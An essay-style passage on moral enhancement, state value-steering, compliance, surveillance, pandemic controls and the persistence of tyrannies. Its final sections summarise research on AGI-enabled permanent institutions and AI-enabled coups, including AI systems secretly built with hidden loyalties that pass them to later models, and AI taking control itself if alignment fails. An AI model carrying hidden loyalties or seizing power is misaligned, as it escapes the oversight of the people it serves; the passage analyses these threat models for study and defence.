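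They begin by pointing out that it is usually much easier to do great harm than equally great good. A driver can kill several people in a few seconds by steering into a crowd, but hardly ever gets the chance to save several people so quickly. Technology has widened this difference, and they fear that it could bring about "ultimate harm", after which worthwhile life on earth would never again be possible.

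Human moral psychology, they continue, developed in small groups with simple tools. People care about relatives and friends and much less about strangers. They discount the distant future, feel far more responsible for harm they cause than for harm they allow, and feel little responsibility for harm that millions of people cause together. They may grieve when one child dies and be hardly more upset when a thousand do. These habits did little damage when nobody could affect people on the other side of the world, but they make it hard to deal with climate change. Democracy alone can't solve the problem because voters have these habits too and choose politicians who go along with them.

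Persson and Savulescu accept that teaching and example have improved people's morals. But they think this improvement has been much slower than the growth of technology, and that there may not be time to wait for more. Studies of twins suggest that altruism and a sense of fairness are partly heritable, so these traits have some biological basis that medicine might be able to affect. Persson and Savulescu did not claim that any suitable treatment existed, but they wanted research to start.

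Persson and Savulescu's argument for moral enhancement works better for some dangers than others. A modest change in many voters might be enough to get a climate treaty through a parliament, but preventing attacks with city-destroying weapons would require enhancing nearly everyone who might use them. Bostrom's calculation about halving the number of attackers applies whether the change comes from drugs or persuasion. Persson and Savulescu partly recognise this, and accept that liberal states may also need more surveillance.

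### Freedom to do wrong

John Harris, a British philosopher who supports many other kinds of enhancement, objected in "Moral Enhancement and Freedom" (*Bioethics*, 2011). He drew on *Paradise Lost*, in which God makes humans able to stand but "free to fall". Harris argued that there is no virtue in doing what one cannot help doing, and that a treatment that made wrongdoing impossible would also destroy morality. He also thought that morality depends on reasoning. A strong reluctance to hurt people is usually good, but sometimes a person has to hurt someone to prevent a much worse harm. Harris therefore preferred education and better thinking.

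Persson and Savulescu replied that a naturally kind person is no less free than a cruel one. If a drug makes someone as kind as a naturally kind person, she has stronger reasons to act well but still decides for herself. They suggested, for example, that men could become more like women in empathy and aggression without becoming less free.

In a 2012 article, they also imagined a "God Machine", a computer that reads everyone's thoughts and changes the mind of anyone about to decide to commit murder or another grave wrong. It doesn't otherwise intervene, and people never notice when it does. They conceded that the machine would take away the freedom to do these things, but thought this might be justified, since prisons also restrict freedom and murder victims lose all of theirs.

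Harris's objection is much stronger against the God Machine than against a mild drug. The machine would stop every forbidden decision in a person's head, and anyone who controlled it could forbid more decisions. A drug that slightly increased sympathy would threaten freedom less, but it would also be much less certain to prevent a catastrophe.

Another objection is that the people who would design, approve and distribute the treatment need enhancing themselves. If human beings are too short-sighted and partial to manage technology, they may mismanage this one too. Persson and Savulescu acknowledged this difficulty, but answered that it applies to every remedy. Imperfect parents sometimes raise children who are better than they are, and flawed politicians have passed good laws. Doing nothing would also leave the decisions to unenhanced people.

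This is a good reply if the first steps are small and other people can correct them. A parent who teaches a child the wrong lesson affects one family, and the child's friends and teachers may correct it. But a government that gave everyone the wrong treatment would change the judgement of the voters and officials who would have to notice the error.

### What drugs and lessons have done

Oxytocin, a hormone involved in childbirth and bonding, was once the most promising candidate. In 2005 Michael Kosfeld and colleagues had men play a game in which they could entrust money to a stranger. Of those who inhaled oxytocin, 45 per cent handed over the maximum, against 21 per cent of those who inhaled a placebo. But in 2020 Carolyn Declerck and colleagues tested 677 men in a study registered in advance and found no overall effect on trust. Carsten De Dreu's team reported in 2011 that oxytocin made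 Dutch men favour their own group, the bias that Persson and Savulescu want to reduce. De Dreu's experiments were also small, so they may prove no more reliable than Kosfeld's.

Antidepressants that raise serotonin have clearer effects, but these may not be moral improvements. Molly Crockett and colleagues found in 2010 that people who had taken one dose of citalopram were less willing to approve of killing one person to save several. They were also less likely to reject an unfair split of money when doing so would have left both players with nothing. Harris and Sarah Chan responded that the drug had made people more reluctant to do harm, which is not the same as making them better. Groups often keep up cooperation by punishing cheats, so a population too gentle to do this might find it harder to cut pollution.

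The best evidence that a drug can change conduct concerns self-control. Paul Lichtenstein and colleagues (2012) studied more than 25,000 people in Sweden with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and compared periods when each person was taking medication with periods when they were not. Crime was 32 per cent lower among men and 41 per cent lower among women during treatment. The effect is large, but it was found in people with a particular disorder, and there is no sign that it came from caring more about others. Better self-control might even help someone planning a careful attack.

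Moral education has a mixed record too. The US government tested seven programmes for improving pupils' character and behaviour in 84 primary schools, assigning schools at random. It reported in 2010 that there was no improvement on average. In 2011, however, Joseph Durlak and colleagues reviewed 213 programmes that taught pupils to manage emotions and get on with others. They found better behaviour and somewhat better grades, although many of the programmes were small and evaluated by their own designers.

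Lessons with a narrow aim can change people's views and behaviour. Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer (2020) assigned 1,332 university students to a class on either the ethics of eating meat or giving to charity. Afterwards, 43 per cent of the first group and 29 per cent of the second agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is wrong. Receipts from campus restaurants showed that the share of the first group's larger purchases containing meat fell from 52 per cent before the class to 45 per cent after it, while the second group's share stayed at 52 per cent. One reading and a fifty-minute discussion produced this change, but the study can't show how long it lasts.

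Stories sometimes change what people think others expect without changing their own beliefs. In Rwanda, Paluck had some communities listen to a radio serial about reconciliation for a year, while others listened to one about health. She reported in 2009 that the reconciliation serial had hardly changed listeners' personal beliefs, but that it had changed their views of what was normal, for example about intermarriage, and that they cooperated more when they had to share something.

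None of these methods has produced the broad and lasting increase in altruism that Persson and Savulescu hoped for. Their argument that such an increase would be useful still stands, but biomedical enhancement has not yet proved to be the faster alternative to education that they proposed.

### When a government does the steering

Governments have more power over young people than researchers do, and can sometimes change their political values. Between 2004 and 2010, China introduced new politics textbooks for senior secondary schools province by province, so students of similar ages used different books. Davide Cantoni and colleagues (2017) surveyed students at Peking University and found that those who had used the new books viewed China's system of government more favourably and trusted free markets less, as officials had intended. The evidence that they also behaved differently was weaker.

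The effects can last a lifetime. Using surveys from 1996 and 2006, Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth (2015) found that Germans schooled under the Nazis were much more antisemitic than those born earlier or later. The difference was largest in districts where antisemitic parties had done well before the First World War. This fits Inglehart's belief that early experience is important, though it also suggests that indoctrination works best where it agrees with what families already think. Indoctrination worked here for a murderous cause, and nothing in the method favours good causes.

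A state can also try to tip conventions among adults. Centola and colleagues mention the "50 Cent Party", people whom the Chinese government has reportedly encouraged to post anonymously on social media to celebrate the nation and distract readers from their grievances. These posters act much like the confederates in the experiment, but their readers have not agreed to take part.

A state programme of value change is therefore a form of central control as well as a way to change culture. An authority has to choose the values, give everyone the treatment or the lessons, and find out whether they worked. A voluntary programme will mostly reach people who are already public-spirited. Persson and Savulescu argued in a 2008 paper that there would be strong reasons to make a safe moral enhancement compulsory, like education or fluoride in water, because those who most needed it would be the least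 likely to want it. Compulsory treatment needs records of who has had it and penalties for those who refuse.

There are milder ways to steer values. A ministry can publish accurate figures about what people think, as the researchers did in Riyadh, and let them draw their own conclusions. A school can teach several moral views and let pupils argue about them. Because these methods leave people free to say no, they can't guarantee a result.

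In 2019, the ethicist Parker Crutchfield argued that if moral enhancement ought to be compulsory, the government should administer it secretly, because this would interfere less with people's lives and be fairer than doing so openly. But people who did not know they were being treated could not object to the choice of values, report side effects or vote to end the programme.

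## When control runs against the values people hold

Hardly any government could treat its whole population in secret. Most control is visible, and it works only if many people cooperate. Officials must enforce the rules, citizens must follow most of them when nobody is watching and report some violators, and voters or party leaders must keep the policy in place. If a rule offends values that are spreading, each of these groups becomes less willing to cooperate. The authority can then give way or enforce the rule more harshly, but harsher enforcement gives people another reason to object. The SRI team forecast this kind of conflict in the 1970s.

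This feedback can level off. Suppose a government tightens enforcement enough to stop 100 offences, and the resentment this causes leads to 50 new ones. Stopping those takes half as much extra enforcement and leads to 25 more. The new offences keep halving, so the government has to stop 200 in total, which takes twice the enforcement it expected. If every 100 offences stopped lead to 90 new ones, it needs ten times as much. Enforcement never catches up only if they lead to 100 or more, so showing that people resent control does not by itself show that control will fail.

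American Prohibition lost the support of officials and voters. The national ban on making and selling alcohol took effect in January 1920. New York repealed its own enforcement law in 1923 and left most of the work to federal agents, some of whom took bribes. In 1929 Congress raised the maximum prison sentence for a first offence from six months to five years, but opposition kept growing, and the states ratified repeal in December 1933. The economists Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel estimated in 1991 that drinking fell to about 30 per cent of its earlier level at first, then recovered to 60 or 70 per cent, so the ban was still having some effect when it was repealed. The Depression also helped to end it, because legal beer offered jobs and tax revenue.

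### Why people obey the law

To measure what makes people comply with the law, the psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago by telephone in the spring of 1984, and 804 of them again a year later. He asked how often they broke everyday laws, such as those against speeding, littering and shoplifting. He also asked whether they thought these acts were wrong, whether they felt obliged to obey the police and courts, and how likely they were to get caught. In *Obeying the Law in America* (2001), Tyler reports that people's own morality influenced compliance most, followed by the legitimacy of the police and courts, and then the risk of punishment. He also cites a review of research on drug use, in which the perceived risk of punishment explained only about 5 per cent of the variation.

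Tyler warns that giving the American police greater powers might reduce their legitimacy and so lower compliance with the law, but he did not test this. His survey also relied on what people admitted about mostly minor offences, and someone who often speeds may decide afterwards that speeding is not wrong. Hamilton (1991), in *Understanding Legal Compliance*, praised the study but pointed out that several causal explanations can fit the same answers. Hamilton also suspected that the theory might hold only in stable and fairly prosperous democracies, because fair procedures may not keep people loyal when food runs short.

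Most later criticism concerns another part of Tyler's theory, which holds that people see the police as legitimate when officers treat them fairly. Surveys almost always find that the two opinions go together, but this does not show that fair treatment comes first. People who already respect the police may remember an encounter as fairer than it was. In *Reassessing the Relationship between Procedural Justice and Police Legitimacy*, Pina-Sánchez and Brunton-Smith (2020) used seven rounds of interviews with 1,354 young American offenders. They found that people who thought the police fairer than usual in one round rarely went on to think them more legitimate than usual in the next. *The Process-Based Model of Policing Revisited* (2025) describes a survey of 617 people in Baltimore that also found little sign of this effect, and some sign of the reverse.

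Experiments are more favourable to fair treatment, though not always to the theory. In *Reforming the police through procedural justice training*, Weisburd, Telep and colleagues (2022) gave half of a group of 28 officers in Tucson, Cambridge and Houston 40 hours of training in fair and respectful policing, then sent the trained and untrained officers to different high-crime streets. The trained officers made over 60 per cent fewer arrests. Recorded crime on their streets was 14 per cent lower relative to the other streets, although calls from the public did not clearly fall. Residents noticed less harassment but did not come to see the police as more legitimate. Nine months may be too short to change that opinion, and untrained officers still did about half of the policing on these streets.

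*Procedural justice and forensic mental health* summarises a review of police training that also found more compliance and cooperation after fair treatment. The average effect on legitimacy was almost as large but too uncertain to distinguish from no effect. Posch reports experiments in Britain and the United States that support a causal role for fair treatment. In *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, Nagin and Telep (2020) remain sceptical that fair treatment reduces serious crimes against people and property, but they think the police should treat people fairly anyway.

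This dispute only slightly weakens Tyler's main result, because the critics question how legitimacy arises more than whether people obey laws they agree with. But the result is a correlation observed in ordinary citizens, not in the apocalyptic residual.

The police also need citizens to report what they see. In 2016 Matthew Desmond and colleagues estimated that Milwaukee residents made about 22,000 fewer emergency calls in the year after a newspaper revealed that police officers had beaten Frank Jude, an unarmed Black man. Michael Zoorob reanalysed the data in 2020 and disputed that calls had fallen because of the story. If Desmond and his colleagues were right, the effect would seriously hamper preventive policing, which needs tips from families and neighbours.

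### When a penalty replaces a motive

Control can also weaken people's existing motives for following rules. Tyler and Mentovich (2023), in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, argue that threats can undermine people's own commitment to rules. The best-known experiment on this took place in ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents were supposed to collect their children by 4 p.m. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, counted late parents for four weeks. They then had six randomly chosen centres charge parents 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for arriving ten or more minutes late. After twelve weeks, the centres dropped the fine without explanation.

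| Average late pick-ups per centre per week | Weeks 1–4, no fine | Weeks 5–16, fine in six centres | Weeks 17–20, no fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled under the fine and stayed high after it ended. In terms of the earlier calculation, the penalty led to more offences than it stopped. The usual explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, and now felt they were paying for a service. Gneezy and Rustichini also suggest that parents had not known what would happen if they were late too often. They might have feared that the centre would expel the child, until they concluded from the fine that nothing worse was likely. In that case the fine removed their fear rather than their guilt, and the experiment would be weaker evidence that control destroys moral motives.

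In a passage that Econlib quotes, the economist Ariel Rubinstein said he found it hard to believe that anyone could have carried out the day-care experiment as described. Gneezy and Rustichini (2005) repeated it in *The Second Day-Care Center Study* and arranged for him to telephone the managers. Lateness rose again, and this time it rose further when the fine ended. It increased most among the families the fine was meant to correct, those who had often been late before.

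Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2020), in *Is a fine still a price?*, found the opposite when they described a similar day-care centre to people in an online survey and asked how they would behave. Fines reduced the lateness people reported, and there was little sign that moral concerns had weakened. A second survey, on income tax, gave similar results. But the day-care respondents were imagining a child and had no real teacher waiting for them, so it was easy to give a dutiful answer.

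Better evidence comes from the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine, which in January 2013 began fining parents who were late to collect their children from its 32 after-school centres. Deschamps and Pénin (2014) report in *La construction d'une sanction* that late pick-ups fell from about 159 a month to 96. The town had worked out the scheme with a group that included parents, and justified it by the trouble that lateness caused staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and in extreme cases a centre could exclude the child. Deschamps and Pénin credit all of these features, but the town introduced them together and there was no comparison group. The threat of exclusion may have caused most of the fall, since parents could not assume that a fine was the worst that could happen.

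Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld studied displaced motives more directly in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006). They anonymously paired Swiss students as principal and agent, and gave the agent 120 units of experimental money. The principal first chose whether to require a minimum transfer or leave the amount entirely to the agent. The agent then decided how much to give, and the principal received two units for each one given up. A purely selfish agent would give the minimum if required and nothing otherwise, so the principal would always earn more by requiring the minimum.

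| Minimum the principal could impose | Average given without control | Average given under control | Principals who chose control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25.1 | 12.2 | 26% |
| 10 | 23.0 | 17.5 | 29% |
| 20 | 26.7 | 25.4 | 48% |

Control made selfish agents give more, but many others gave less because they took it as a sign of distrust. With a minimum of 5, the decreases were much larger than the increases, while with a minimum of 20 the two nearly cancelled out. When the rules of the experiment set a minimum of 10, agents gave much more than when a principal chose to impose the same minimum. People may therefore resent a law less if it applies to everyone and they do not read it as an accusation.

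In an early attempt to repeat the result, Ploner and Ziegelmeyer (2007) also found hidden costs, but they subtitled their report "An Unsuccessful Replication Study". Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2011), in *Hidden costs of control*, ran four repetitions with 476 students. These largely confirmed that control makes some people give less, but the loss was usually too small to cancel the gain from control. In a further experiment, 228 students received a flat fee regardless of anyone's choices, and the hidden costs clearly exceeded the benefits. People may therefore express more resentment of control when no money is at stake than they act on when it is.

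These experiments suggest that the loss of people's own motives matters most when the penalty is small and people already behaved fairly well without it. A government that imposes long prison sentences and catches most offenders has less reason to worry about losing goodwill. Goodwill matters more where offences are hard to detect, as in a laboratory where scientists would have warned one another about a dangerous project without the penalties.

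### What people stop reading

Surveillance can also affect people who have broken no rule. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jon Penney examined whether people had become more cautious about what they read after Snowden's revelations of June 2013. He used a US government list of terms related to terrorism to choose 48 Wikipedia articles, on subjects such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks. He also asked 415 people online how sensitive each subject was, for instance whether they would delete their browser history after reading about it.

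The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) reports that the terrorism-related articles Penney studied received 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014. Penney fitted one trend line to the months before the Snowden revelations and another to the months after. The gap between the lines at the time of the revelations showed an immediate drop in views of about 30 per cent. Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects* (2016), a notice from the research centre where Penney was a fellow, adds that views fell more for the subjects people had rated as most sensitive. The Express Tribune's *Traffic to Wikipedia terrorism entries plunged after Snowden revelations, study finds* reports that articles about American security agencies lost far fewer readers.

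The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The Signpost notes that the counts covered only desktop computers, at a time when readers were moving to phones. That shift would normally cause a gradual decline rather than a sudden one, but it makes the trend lines less reliable. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may also have exaggerated the drop by increasing interest in terrorism shortly before the revelations. An earlier study found that Google searches for sensitive terms fell by only 5 per cent.

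Nearly all of these readers were harmless, and voters need to read about terrorism to judge laws against it. If the same caution leads people to hide their objections, officials underestimate the resistance and may keep tightening the rules until opposition appears suddenly.

### What the pandemic showed about fear

The COVID-19 pandemic put much of the world under strict control at almost the same time. In *Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis*, Marcella Alsan and colleagues surveyed several hundred thousand people in 15 countries, including China, the United States and much of Western Europe. They asked whether people would give up some of their rights, privacy or democratic procedures to protect public health. Many would, especially those worried about their own health, but poorer people were less willing. Willingness was high in China and comparatively low in the United States. It declined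 gradually during the pandemic, then levelled off.

This supports Bostrom's expectation that people would accept severe measures after a catastrophe, but suggests that their acceptance would weaken with time. Similarly, in Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who thought they would have to give up some civil liberties to curb terrorism fell from 55 per cent in late 2001 to 40 per cent in 2011. Politicians who impose control may benefit for a while. New Zealand closed its border and eliminated the virus for long periods, and voters gave Jacinda Ardern's party an outright majority in October 2020. The party lost power in 2023, although rising prices probably hurt it more than memories of lockdown.

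People's behavior changed less than their statements did. Anna Petherick and colleagues (2021) found that people in 14 countries kept their distance from others somewhat less as 2020 went on, but wore masks more. A mask is little trouble to wear, and other people can see who isn't wearing one, so a norm could partly replace enforcement.

The psychologist Michele Gelfand and colleagues (2021) compared 57 countries by how strict their cultures were. A "tight" culture, such as Singapore's, has strong norms and little tolerance for people who break them, while a "loose" one, such as Brazil's, is more permissive. After allowing for wealth, age and several other differences, they estimated that by mid-October 2020 loose countries had recorded about five times as many Covid-19 cases per person as tight ones, and nearly nine times as many deaths. This suggests that the same rule achieves more where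 people already expect one another to conform.

Gelfand's result is a correlation from the first ten months of a pandemic that lasted years. Several of the tight countries were in East Asia, where governments had learned from earlier outbreaks, and countries differed in how well they counted cases. New Zealand, an important exception, has a fairly loose culture but had very few deaths. A loose culture can evidently accept strict rules when people see the danger and trust the government.

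Covid-19 vaccination provided a test of whether compulsion causes refusal. When Katrin Schmelz and Samuel Bowles (2021) surveyed Germans, 3.3 per cent said they would firmly refuse the vaccine if it was voluntary, and 16.5 per cent if the government enforced it. Several governments later required a certificate of vaccination, recovery or a recent test to enter places such as restaurants. Miquel Oliu-Barton and colleagues (2022) estimated that by the end of 2021 the certificates had raised vaccination by 13 percentage points in France, 10 in Italy and 6 in Germany. If anyone refused out of resentment, the certificates led many more to get vaccinated. But Jeremy Ward and colleagues found that many vaccinated French people still doubted the vaccine, so the pressure had got them vaccinated without removing their doubts.

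### The end of zero-COVID

China's government kept strict Covid-19 controls much longer than most governments did. Under its "zero-COVID" policy, officials tested whole cities, moved infected people to quarantine centres and confined millions to their homes. Most of Shanghai's 25 million people spent about two months under lockdown in the spring of 2022. On 24 November a fire in a block of flats in Urumqi, in the far west, killed ten people by the official count. Many Chinese people believed that lockdown barriers had trapped the victims, which officials denied. In the following days crowds protested in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities, and many protesters held up blank sheets of paper to represent what censorship stopped them from saying. On 7 December the government dropped most of its controls.

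The obvious explanation is that the protests forced the government to act. Public anger had been growing for months, and some protesters in Shanghai even called for Xi Jinping to resign, which was very dangerous. According to European officials, Xi told a visiting EU leader that the protesters were mainly students frustrated by three years of the pandemic. If their account is accurate, he had at least taken notice of the protesters.

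Others think the policy had already failed to contain the virus. The Omicron variant spread much faster than earlier ones, and by late November China was recording about 40,000 infections a day, more than ever before. Tracing and isolating so many people's contacts was becoming impossible. Local governments were also running out of money for tests and quarantine, as their income from land sales fell. The central government had begun to relax the rules on 11 November, almost two weeks before the fire.

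The timing fits a mixture of these causes. The relaxation on 11 November shows that leaders already wanted to ease the burden of the policy, but it left most of the system in place. Leaders planning an orderly exit would hardly have chosen the start of winter, when only about 40 per cent of people over 80 had received a booster. Protest could explain the haste, and so could an outbreak that officials could no longer contain. Hong Xiao and colleagues later estimated that there were 1.87 million excess deaths among people over 30 in the next two months.

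The episode shows that control can lose support without an election like the one that ended India's Emergency. But police soon suppressed the protests and detained some participants, and the party's wider system of surveillance and censorship survived. Resistance helped end one policy without reducing the government's power to impose another. The reversal also makes the Chinese answers in Alsan's surveys harder to interpret. Either willingness to accept control had fallen a great deal by late 2022, or some people had been careful about what they told the researchers.

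### Do younger people want more control?

The argument that control will conflict with emerging values assumes that those values favour freedom from control, which may not always be true. People who score high on Welzel's emancipative values care about choice, but many also want governments to protect vulnerable people, sometimes by restricting others. In May 2020, Pew found that 87 per cent of Democrats were more worried that American states would lift pandemic restrictions too quickly than too slowly, compared with 47 per cent of Republicans. Democrats are on average more permissive than Republicans about divorce, abortion and homosexuality, but in this case they wanted more control.

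In 2016 and 2017, the political scientists Roberto Foa and Yascha Mounk used the World Values Survey to argue that young people in rich democracies were losing their attachment to democracy. About 72 per cent of Americans born in the 1930s gave the highest score when asked how important it was to live in a democracy, but only about 30 per cent of those born since 1980 did. The share of all Americans who thought army rule would be good rose from one in 16 in 1995 to one in six.

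Critics replied that much of this came from how Foa and Mounk had presented the data. People answered the question about democracy on a scale from 1 to 10, and Foa and Mounk counted only those who chose 10. Erik Voeten pointed out that the average scores of older and younger people were much closer together. Pippa Norris found that the pattern did not hold in many other Western countries. Amy Alexander and Christian Welzel argued that young people had also been less attached to democracy in earlier surveys, so some of the difference might disappear as the current generation aged. These were good objections to the claim of a general collapse, but they did not settle the American case. In 2023 Christopher Claassen and Pedro Magalhães combined many American surveys and concluded that support for democracy had declined from one generation to the next.

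Newer surveys mostly show a difference between age groups. In a 2023 survey of 30 countries for the Open Society Foundations, 57 per cent of people aged 18 to 35 preferred democracy to any other form of government, compared with 71 per cent of those over 55. Army rule was considered a good way to run a country by 42 per cent of the younger group and 20 per cent of the older. In 2025 the polling company YouGov surveyed about 6,700 people aged 16 to 26 in seven European countries for the TUI Foundation. Again 57 per cent preferred democracy to any alternative, while 21 per cent would favour authoritarian rule under certain unspecified circumstances.

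Single surveys like these cannot separate the effect of being young from that of belonging to a new generation. Many also recruit people who volunteer to answer questions online for small rewards, and some of these people click through without reading. Their careless answers can make extreme opinions look much more common among the young than they are. In one such poll, 20 per cent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but only 3 per cent did when Pew put the same question to a randomly recruited panel in 2024.

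People who would accept a strong leader might still object to wearing a camera round their neck, so questions about surveillance are more relevant to Bostrom's proposal. In 2023 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, asked 2,000 Americans whether the government should install cameras in every home to reduce domestic violence, abuse and other crimes. Only 14 per cent were in favour. Support was 29 per cent among those under 30, though the true figure may be lower because this poll also used an online panel. The question did not mention who would watch the footage or what would happen to families who covered the lens.

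## Control that prevents later change

Popular resistance can wear down a government that needs its people's cooperation, but no popular revolt came close to removing Hitler, Stalin or Mao, and Stalin and Mao ruled until they died. The economist Bryan Caplan asks whether regimes like theirs had to be short-lived in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He calls a regime totalitarian if it tries to remake how its people think and behave, and therefore controls the press, the army and the economy and rules through police terror. If such regimes inherently bring about their own collapse, the world can wait for the next one to fall, but if they fell by accident, a later one might learn from their mistakes and stay in power indefinitely.

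### How tyrannies have ended

Caplan thinks most of the evidence points to accident. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany after Hitler invaded the Soviet Union and declared war on the United States. His generals had wanted a less aggressive policy, and Caplan sees no reason why a more cautious Hitler could not have ruled for life.

The Soviet Union and China changed course because new leaders came to power. After Stalin's death in 1953, Nikita Khrushchev released most of the slave labourers and told party members that Stalin had been a tyrant, which demoralised them. The leaders who removed Khrushchev stopped discussion of Stalin's tyranny, but they grew old, and in 1985 the party chose the 54-year-old Mikhail Gorbachev, who lost control of his moderate reforms. In China, Deng Xiaoping won the struggle that followed Mao's death in 1976 and in effect returned farming to private hands. According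 to Caplan, the new leaders were simply unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth. He denies that either system had become unworkable, since communist rule was most secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and conditions were fairly good when the reforms began.

They had lost faith partly because they could see other countries. Senior officials were the people most likely to travel, and they found that foreigners were richer and happier. A regime can prevent such comparisons, as communist Albania did and North Korea does, but it then stops learning from its rivals and falls behind, until they can remove it at little risk. North Korea may have escaped this dilemma in a way Caplan does not discuss. The Kim family has twice passed power from father to son, and the country's nuclear weapons make an attack very risky for its much richer neighbours.

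Caplan says less about the people who carry out a tyrant's orders. In December 1989 the Romanian army changed sides within days of the first shootings, and Ceaușescu fell. In August 1991 an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the hardliners' coup against Gorbachev collapsed. But a regime only needs enough of its soldiers to obey. When General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops into Beijing in May 1989, the Chinese leadership arrested him and sent in the army under other officers.

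People can also leave their country, as about 2.7 million East Germans did before their government built the Berlin Wall in 1961. A central objection to a single world state in the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* is that nobody could "vote with their feet" against it.

| What has ended or weakened tyrannies | Under a world government | Under total surveillance |
|---|---|---|
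| A successor with different ideas | Less likely, as he would know no freer country | Little change, unless it reveals private doubts |
| Foreign rivals | None left | Little change |
| Soldiers and police who refuse orders | They have no refuge abroad | They can hardly plan together |
| New ideas | None arrive from abroad | People are afraid to discuss them |
| Emigration | Nowhere to go | Easier to stop |

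Bostrom's general solution to a vulnerable world needs both of these powers, and together they would weaken every check in the table.

### Caplan's estimate

Caplan worries much less about surveillance than about world government. After Stalin, the Soviet regime kept people in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year, so a camera in every home would have added little. The main danger to such a regime is a secret sceptic who rises through the party. Caplan therefore fears brain scans that could find this person, drugs that make people docile, and genetic tests for independent thinking that could prevent his birth. He also fears medicine that would keep a dictator alive. Some of these technologies are still remote. Genes have some influence on political views, for example, but no genetic test can reliably identify a future reformer.

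Niebuhr doubted that a world government could hold together, whereas Caplan worries that it might last too long. Caplan expects that a world government, if one ever forms, will begin democratically, perhaps by growing out of regional unions or a global environmental agency. An agency strong enough to control pollution everywhere would end up running much of each member's economy. If this government later became totalitarian, it could let science and the economy stagnate without falling behind any rival. Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present order does. Bostrom has also suggested that a country with a great technological lead could take over the world by force. Caplan replied that, with modern communications, no country could keep such a lead long enough to do so.

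He estimates a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand years. He lowers the estimate to 0.1 per cent if the number of countries does not fall, and raises it to 25 per cent if the number falls to one. If genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, he puts the chance at 3 per cent if parents are free to choose how to use it and 10 per cent if governments regulate it extensively.

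Caplan offers these probabilities as personal judgements, so that people can see exactly where they disagree. To be consistent, he must put the chance of a single world state at no more than 20 per cent, since he estimates the risk at 25 per cent under such a state and 5 per cent overall. He admits that the historical evidence is thin, because the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell together and count as roughly one case.

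He adds that tyranny would make other disasters more likely, because frightened officials do not report bad news. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. But Stalin's government built an atomic bomb remarkably fast once he made it the top priority, so a tyranny might deal well with a danger it recognised.

### Institutions that never forget

Caplan considers human tyrants with better tools. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman examine what could happen if rulers handed their work to machines. They assume that people will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They argue that AGI would make it possible to build an institution that pursued almost any chosen values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

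Such an institution would first have to preserve its goals. Later readers of a written constitution have to guess what its drafters would have thought about a new case, but they could ask a stored AI mind. Computers can correct small errors in its data, and some copies would survive any local disaster if they were kept in many places.

It would then have to keep acting on those goals. AI systems would replace officials and soldiers, who grow old and can refuse orders. But the systems would still need to learn about the world, and what they learn might change their values. To prevent this, Finnveden and his colleagues suggest often resetting them to a tested state, having less experienced versions check more experienced ones, and letting several copies vote.

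The vote works well against random mistakes. If each of three copies independently decides wrongly one time in 100, the majority will be wrong about 3 times in 10,000, and with five copies about once in 100,000. But an argument that misleads one copy may mislead all of them. To prevent this, the institution could keep its systems away from such arguments or even halt progress in philosophy and technology. It would then be stable, but it would have given up the means of discovering that its values were wrong.

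Finally, the institution would need so much military and economic power that nobody could challenge it. It could then watch everyone closely enough to stop them from building a rival institution or weapons of mass destruction, or from escaping into space.

All this depends on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. Nobody yet knows how to do this reliably. Finnveden and his colleagues think it should be possible given enough time, since a dominant institution would need only human-level systems and could use slow, inefficient methods. If it proves impossible, they expect AI systems to take control themselves. They are fairly confident that an institution could preserve information and defend itself, but less sure that it could keep its goals fixed.

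The claim is only that lasting institutions are feasible, and most people may not want one they could never change. But a government could reach that point gradually, securing itself first for a few decades and later for centuries. Stability could also protect good things, such as human rights or a ban on certain weapons. An institution could resist every change except one that people had voted for.

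The paper includes an analysis by Anders Sandberg that weakens Caplan's emphasis on succession. It suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. But that average includes many weak rulers, so it provides little evidence about the few who, like Stalin and Mao, had no serious rivals left.

### Coups that need few people

A group that wanted to build such an institution would first have to take power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how it might do so. Coup plotters have always needed soldiers to fight for them and officials to run the country, and some plots have failed because these people refused to help. If AI systems could do this work, a few people might be able to take power without them.

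The report describes three ways this could happen. A head of state or a company executive might openly deploy AI systems that obey only one person. Someone might secretly build a loyalty into systems that appear to follow the law, and those systems might pass it on to later models they help design. Or a few people might have sole use of AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking and designing weapons. Davidson and his colleagues recommend rules against AI that helps with coups, independent checks for hidden loyalties, and sharing access to the most capable systems among several bodies that can restrain one another.

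These scenarios assume that AI will surpass the best human experts in these fields, and that armies and ministries will rely on it heavily. A coup would be much harder if rival companies had equally good systems or if armies kept people in the chain of command. One reader of the report also pointed out that plotters would have to trust AI to seize power with little human oversight, so a disloyal system could easily take power for itself. This risk might deter careful plotters, but it makes reckless ones more dangerous because they could lose control to the AI.

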